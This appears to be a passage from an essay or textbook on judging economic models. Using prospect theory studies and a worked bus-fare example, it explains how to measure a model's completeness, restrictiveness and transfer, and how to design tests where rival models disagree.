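It makes more sense to compare models with each other than with the truth. Lakatos thought scientists were right to keep a refuted theory until they had a better one, and calculating the odds in favor of a model requires a rival model. But the best of three bad models may still be useless. Economists can guard against this by measuring how accurately each model predicts, relative to a benchmark rule and the best possible prediction.

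### Completeness

Suppose that on new data a benchmark rule has an average error of 1.0 and a model has an error of 0.7. The model removes 30% of the error, which sounds mediocre. But if the best available predictor, working from the same information, still has an error of 0.6, nobody could have removed more than 40%. The model's completeness is the share of the achievable improvement that it captures:

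completeness = (1.0 − 0.7) ÷ (1.0 − 0.6) = 75%

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, measured the completeness of prospect theory using data from 179 students in Zurich. Each student looked at 50 gambles and stated the sure sum they considered as good as each one. The benchmark rule, which predicts that people value a gamble at its average payoff, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Prospect theory's error was 68.43, about a third lower. The best possible prediction for a gamble is the average of the sums the students stated, and even that had an error of 65.58 because the students disagreed with one another. Prospect theory was therefore 92% complete, meaning that it achieved 92% of the possible reduction in error from the benchmark.

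A researcher can use this to decide what to do next. If a model is 92% complete, there is little point in trying new equations with the same inputs. Better predictions would need new information, such as each student's answers to other gambles. By contrast, a leading model of how people make up "random" sequences of heads and tails was only 14% complete. It reduced the error by only 0.0008, partly because hardly anything about the sequences was predictable. But it still missed most of what was predictable, so new equations with the same inputs could improve it.

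A nearly complete model can also predict very badly. In the Fragile Families contest, a benchmark with four variables did almost as well as the best of 160 teams, so it was nearly complete by that standard, but it predicted individual children's outcomes poorly.

The score depends on choices that a modeller could abuse. A weak benchmark inflates it. If a better simple rule had an error of 0.8 in the first example, completeness would fall from 75% to 50%. Averaging the answers gives a good estimate of the best possible error only when many people have faced exactly the same situation, which is common in laboratories and rare elsewhere. Economists with other data usually substitute a machine-learning algorithm, and if the algorithm misses a pattern in the data, the economic model looks more complete than it is.

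A model's measured completeness also depends on which cases the modeller chooses. Fudenberg and Kleinberg's group tested a model in which people think a limited number of steps ahead in a game. It was 97% complete for games in which one move is clearly best against an opponent who plays at random, and 68% complete for two other sets of games. Testing only the first kind of game would have suggested that the model left almost nothing to explain.

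Machine learning sometimes finds little that economists have missed. Liang (2025) reviews the comparisons in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. Economic models predict almost as well as the algorithms for simple gambles with known odds and for average cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They predict much less well than the algorithms for gambles with unknown odds and for people's moves in an unfamiliar game. Nobody has yet found a rule for telling in advance on which problems the algorithms will predict much better.

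### Restrictiveness

A model may be complete because it is right or because it could have fitted almost anything. Schorfheide and Wolpin's remedy was to hold data back, but a very flexible model will pass that test as well if the held-back data resemble the rest. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, measure flexibility directly, without using any real answers:

1. They invent a set of answers at random, subject to a few conditions that any sensible theory would accept. For gambles, each sure sum must lie between the two prizes, and a plainly better gamble must get a higher sum.
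2. They choose the model's parameters to fit the invented answers as closely as possible, and record the remaining error.
3. They repeat this many times and divide the model's average error by the benchmark rule's.

The result is the model's restrictiveness, where 0 means the model can fit anything and 1 means it fits random answers no better than the benchmark does.

Measuring how far a model is from the invented answers works better than counting the answers it fits exactly. A model that predicts only that more people will ride this year than last year rules out about half of all possible pairs of ridership figures. A model that predicts the two figures will add up to an even number also rules out about half, but it is never wrong by more than one rider, so its distance score is close to 0.

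| What the model predicts | Model | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of gambles with two prizes | Prospect theory | 0.28 | 95% |
| Value of gambles with two prizes | Disappointment aversion | 0.47 | 27% |
| Moves in unfamiliar games | Best reply to a random opponent, with errors | 0.97 | 73% |
| Loan take-up in 43 Indian villages | One measure of how well connected village leaders are | 0.98 | 26% |
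| Loan take-up in 43 Indian villages | Model of news spreading from person to person | 0.93 | 7% |

In disappointment aversion theory, people give extra weight to outcomes they value less than the gamble itself. The theory predicts the students' answers much less accurately than prospect theory does, but prospect theory would also have come fairly close to most answers the students might have given. Prospect theory's 95% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The games model is more impressive because it could have fitted very few other results.

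Prospect theory's restrictiveness rises to 0.57 for gambles with three prizes and to 0.83 for gambles with six. Complicated gambles are therefore a better test of whether the theory is right, because a good fit would be harder to get by luck.

The village data show that a detailed model can do worse than a simple one on both measures. The data covered who knew whom in each village and which leaders heard about the loans first. A model that traced the news along these connections was more flexible and less accurate than a linear model with one variable. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang call their version of the model very stylised, so the result is a reason to doubt that version, not the idea that news travels through friends.

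When one model is more complete and the other more restrictive, as with the two theories of gambles, the measures don't pick a winner. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines fit and flexibility into a single score, in which lower is better:

score = −log(probability of the data under the best-fitting parameters) + log(the sum of the same best-fit probability over every data set that could have occurred)

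Suppose a fare change can have four outcomes. A model that can be adjusted to make any of them certain fits perfectly, so its first term is 0, but its second is log 4. A rigid model that gives each outcome a 25% chance has a first term of log 4 and a second of 0. The two models tie, which seems right, since neither provides any information about which outcome will happen. A model that can be adjusted to make either of two outcomes certain, and rules out the others, scores log 2 if one of the two happens.

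Cueva tested methods for choosing between models on simulated answers to gambles. Some of the data came from expected utility theory and the rest from a rival theory in which people distort probabilities. Both theories had two parameters, but the rival was much more flexible. When expected utility had generated the data, the usual criteria, which penalise a model for its number of parameters, picked it only 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data, picked it 68% of the time, and Cueva's score picked it 99% of the time. When the rival had generated the data, every method picked it at least 99% of the time.

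With real data, the true theory is probably not among the models being compared. Computing the score also requires a full account of how people's errors are distributed, which most theories don't include. And the score ranks models on data already collected, whereas a government usually wants to know about conditions it hasn't seen.

### Transfer

Transfer is how well a model predicts in a setting other than the one it was fitted to. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compares expected utility and prospect theory with two general-purpose machine-learning methods, using answers to questions about gambles from 44 groups of people in 14 published papers.

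Both machine-learning methods beat both economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups when each method was fitted to some members of a group and used to predict the others. Prospect theory's typical error was only 6% larger than that of a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. The researchers then fitted each method to one group, used it to predict another, and divided its error by the lowest error any of the methods achieved when fitted to the new group itself. For the middle 90% of pairings, this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest often predicted a new group as well as prospect theory did, but in its worst cases the ratio was much higher.

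The gap vanished when the researchers used only groups that had faced the same gambles, so the random forest had trouble with new gambles rather than with new people. It could not work out the value of a $500 gamble from answers about $20 ones, whereas prospect theory has an equation that covers both. A structural model of commuters has the same advantage over a record of past fares.

Andrews and colleagues' evidence doesn't show that theory always transfers better than machine learning, because it covers only algorithms trained from scratch on one narrow data set. The language models in Vivalt's study, which had learned from an enormous range of text rather than one group's answers, predicted new trials much better than simple rules did.

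Economic theories can also transfer badly. A planner with no local data has to borrow parameters from published studies, so *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) tested theories with parameter values from the literature. For gambles about winning money, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted to the Zurich students' answers. For gambles about losing money, it did worse than guessing the midpoint between the two prizes. Averaged over both kinds, it did much worse than the rule that people value a gamble at its average payoff, which has no parameters to borrow.

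These studies measure how well models transfer to new people and new gambles, but transfer to a new policy is harder to measure. Andrews and colleagues' method assumes that the new setting resembles a random draw from the same pool as the old ones, and they point out that this probably doesn't hold for a city before and after a reform. The method would work with data on many reforms, each with a forecast made before it and a result after it. For models of individual choice, there is little such data so far beyond BART and Boston.

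### Finding where the models disagree

The office can still choose its own test, and the most useful one is where the rival models' predictions are furthest apart. Suppose that the national government offers to support a large cut in the city's fare. The fare has always been between $1.80 and $2.20, and 100,000 people ride each day at $2.00. Two models fit this record:

- the curve: riders = 100,000 × (fare ÷ 2)^−0.3
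- the straight line: riders = 130,000 − 15,000 × fare

| Fare | Curve | Straight line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.20 | 97,200 | 97,000 | 200 |
| $2.00 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| $1.80 | 103,200 | 103,000 | 200 |
| $1.00 | 123,100 | 115,000 | 8,100 |
| $0.50 | 151,600 | 122,500 | 29,100 |

Past data can't distinguish between the two models, but the choice matters a great deal if the proposed fare is 50 cents. Say the council values each extra rider at $4 because it wants quieter roads, and extra passengers cost nothing to carry. The curve predicts that the cut would bring 51,600 extra riders, worth $206,000 a day, and lose $124,000 in fares, for a net gain of $82,000. The straight line predicts 22,500 extra riders, worth $90,000, and $139,000 in lost fares, for a net loss of $49,000.

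How much a test can reveal depends on the gap between the predictions, D, and the chance error of the measurement, s. If the errors follow a bell curve and the result lands exactly on one model's prediction, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of

e^(D² ÷ 2s²)

If two models' predictions differ by an amount equal to the chance error, a result that matches one prediction favors that model by a factor of only 1.6. The factor is 7 when the gap is twice the chance error and 90 when it is three times. Doubling the gap has the same effect as quadrupling the sample, which halves the chance error.

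One of the office's possible tests is to wait for more years like the past ones. If other influences move the annual figure by about 1,000 riders, the 200-rider gap between the models' predictions is a fifth of the error, and even fifty such years would multiply the odds of one model over the other by less than 3.

A fare lottery could distinguish the curve from the straight line. If the standard deviation of trips per person is about equal to the mean, the sample-size formula gives about 4.8 million people in each group for a 10% fare rise, but only about 190 if the winners pay a 50-cent fare. The lottery should include residents who never take the bus, because many of the extra riders would have to come from among them. It would still not measure crowding, which would appear only when everyone paid 50 cents.

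The office could also look for somewhere that has already tried very cheap buses. Tallinn, the capital of Estonia, made public transport free for registered residents in 2013, and researchers found that its use had risen by 14% after one year. The straight line predicts a 30% rise when buses are free, and the curve predicts an infinite number of riders. This favours the straight line, but only weakly, because many people in Tallinn had already travelled free or at a discount. Or, if one suburb in the city has an old 80-cent fare, the office can withhold that suburb's records from the modellers and test how well both models predict them, much as Keane and Wolpin did with Texas.

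Before any of these tests, each modeller has to fix the parameters, or at least a range for them. If the record allows exponents from −0.25 to −0.35, and equivalent slopes for the straight line, the curve predicts 141,000 to 162,000 riders at 50 cents, and the line predicts 119,000 to 126,000. The ranges don't overlap, so the test can distinguish the models. But if the curve's defenders could change the exponent to −0.15 afterwards, the curve would fit a result of 122,500 almost perfectly, and the test could no longer distinguish them.

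Two models of the whole economy may disagree where nobody would think to look. Liang describes work by Fudenberg and Liang that used an algorithm to find such places. They trained it on past experiments to predict which games a simple theory of play would get wrong, generated a large set of new games, and had people play those on which the algorithm predicted the theory would fail. The theory did poorly, and another model better explained the pattern in people's moves. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan did something similar for expected utility. Their procedure found Allais's paradox by itself, along with violations that no one had recorded, and experiments confirmed them. Cases chosen to break a theory are good for comparing it with a rival, but the theory's average error on them exaggerates its error on ordinary ones.

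### When no affordable test separates the models

The lottery in the example would be cheap, and the council can calculate its value. If the council gives each model a 50% chance of being right, cutting the fare without a test gains $17,000 a day on average. If a test first identified the right model, the council would gain $82,000 a day in half the cases and nothing in the other half, an average of $41,000. Knowing which model is right is therefore worth up to $24,000 a day. Many governments can't run such a test, either because the policy can't be assigned by lottery, as with a country's interest rate, or because the decision is due too soon.

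One response is Bayesian averaging, which weights each model in proportion to its initial probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. The curve and the straight line fit the past equally well, so the data don't change the weights the council first set. But the council only has to decide whether the curve's weight is above 37%, because above that, cutting the fare pays on average.

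The weights depend on which models are on the list. If three people submit slightly different curves and one submits a straight line, equal weights give the curves 75% only because there are more of them. If ridership at 50 cents depends mainly on whether the buses are already full, both models are wrong, and any weighted average of them will be wrong too. Averaging is still often better than picking one model at random. The combined COVID-19 projections, for example, were better than the typical single team's.

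Another response is to act only on what the models agree about. Both models imply that any fare cut reduces fare income, and that cutting the fare to $1.80 isn't worth it because each extra rider would cost $4.40 or $4.90 in lost fares. Central banks face this problem on a larger scale. In the late 1990s Andrew Levin, Volker Wieland and John Williams tested rules for setting interest rates in four different models of the American economy. Simple rules did reasonably well in all four, while complicated rules tuned to one model could do badly in another.

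Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, count an outcome as a theory's prediction only if it follows in every plausible model of the situation. If it follows in only some, the theory makes no prediction, but economists can still use it to criticise claims. The paper's example is a government that plans a higher tax on some good and estimates the revenue from current sales. An economist may not know how far sales will fall, or even be certain that they will, but can point out that the estimate assumes they won't change. Similarly, both bus models contradict a councillor's claim that cheap fares will pay for themselves, although they don't establish whether the cut is a good idea.

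Criticism of this kind is easier than prediction, and perhaps too easy, because a critic needs only one plausible model in which an argument fails, and a clever economist can usually build one. The value of the criticism therefore depends on how plausible the model is, which again has to be judged from evidence.

A third response is to keep several models and use each where it fits. Dani Rodrik defended this in *Economics Rules* (2015), arguing that economics advances mostly by adding models to a collection rather than by replacing old ones with better ones. For example, a minimum wage reduces employment in a model with many competing employers, but can raise it in a model where one employer dominates the town. Neither model is the true one, and the economist's job is to find out which resembles the town being studied.

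Gilboa and the same co-authors had given a theory of this practice in a 2014 paper on economic models as analogies. They proposed that economists often use a model as an invented case rather than a general law, and reason from it to a real situation as a doctor might reason from a previous patient. For example, a model might have a bank with two depositors. If both leave their money in, each ends up with 10. If only one withdraws, that one gets 8 and the other gets nothing. If both withdraw, each gets 2. Each depositor therefore does best by making the same choice as the other. The model doesn't forecast a run on any particular bank, but someone who understands it will know that a sound bank can suffer one.

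### Whether any model is ever dropped

If every failure only means that an economist chose the wrong model, no failure counts against the models themselves. The same problem arose with Friedman's cigarette makers, but here it applies to a whole discipline. In 2014 Paul Pfleiderer, who teaches finance at Stanford, made a sharper version of this complaint about what he called "chameleon" models. These have doubtful assumptions, but their authors draw conclusions from them about real policy. When somebody questions the assumptions, the authors reply that it is only a model. One of Pfleiderer's examples was a paper arguing that it is best for banks to borrow very heavily.

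Rodrik replies that economists can check their choice of model. He recommends checking the assumptions that drive the result, then the mechanism, then the model's direct implications, and finally the side effects it predicts. For the minimum wage, an economist can find out how many employers there are, whether workers leave for other jobs when their pay gets worse, and whether employers have vacancies they can't fill at the going wage. These checks can show that a model doesn't fit a particular town, even if nobody ever declares the model false in general. Pfleiderer similarly wanted economists to compare a model's assumptions with what they already know about the world before taking its conclusions seriously.

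This works only if economists choose the model before they see the outcome. If they may choose afterwards, they can call the competitive model right wherever employment fell and the dominant-employer model right wherever it rose. There is little evidence that they usually choose beforehand, so the objection fairly describes much of what economists do. But having many models doesn't make this unavoidable. An economist can write down in advance which model applies and why, as Pathak and Shi did for their own test in Boston, and over time these choices will form a record of how often each was right.

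Repeated tests can rule out a model in practice. If a model and its rival start with even chances, three independent tests that each favour the rival by 10 to 1 cut the model's probability of being the better one to about 0.1%, and a government can ignore it from then on. An analyst can also stop using a model for one purpose and keep it for another. After Meese and Rogoff, there was little reason to use the exchange-rate models of the 1970s to forecast next month's dollar, but a teacher can still use them to show how a country's money supply might affect its currency.

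### The purpose sets the test

Whether a model should go depends on what somebody wants to do with it, and different uses need different tests.

| Use | What a test has to show |
|---|---|
| Forecasting next year's riders | Smaller errors than the clerk's rule, in several years that the modeller had not seen |
| Predicting the effect of an untried fare | The right effect, in a trial or a place with fares outside the range used for fitting |
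| Explaining why ridership fell | That the causes in the model were really at work, and that rival explanations fit less well |
| Working out what a theory implies | That the results hold over a wide range of parameter values, and that the program has no errors |
| Showing that something can happen | One correct example |
| Suggesting ideas | Nothing about the world, but each idea needs its own test |

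One example is enough to show that something can happen, so Granovetter's crowd model succeeds in showing that two nearly identical crowds can behave completely differently. Granovetter didn't offer it as a way to forecast riots, and it would fail as one, because nobody knows how many others each person in a real crowd would wait for before joining in.

A model can explain well without predicting well, and vice versa. A model that attributes last year's fall in bus ridership to a new tram line may explain that fall but be no help in predicting next year's ridership unless someone knows where the next tram line will go. The clerk's rule predicts ridership without explaining it. To decide how many drivers to hire in January, the council needs only a prediction, so it would be right to prefer the rule to the equation if the rule had smaller errors.

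People go wrong when they trust a model for a new use because it worked well for an old one, for instance by trusting an equation about a 50-cent fare because it has forecast ridership well for ten years. The modeller has to justify the model again for each new use, which includes stating beforehand how accurate it must be and under what conditions anyone may rely on it. For the 50-cent fare, the model must be accurate enough to tell whether there will be more than about 33,000 extra riders, the number at which the $4 value the council places on each one just covers the lost fares.
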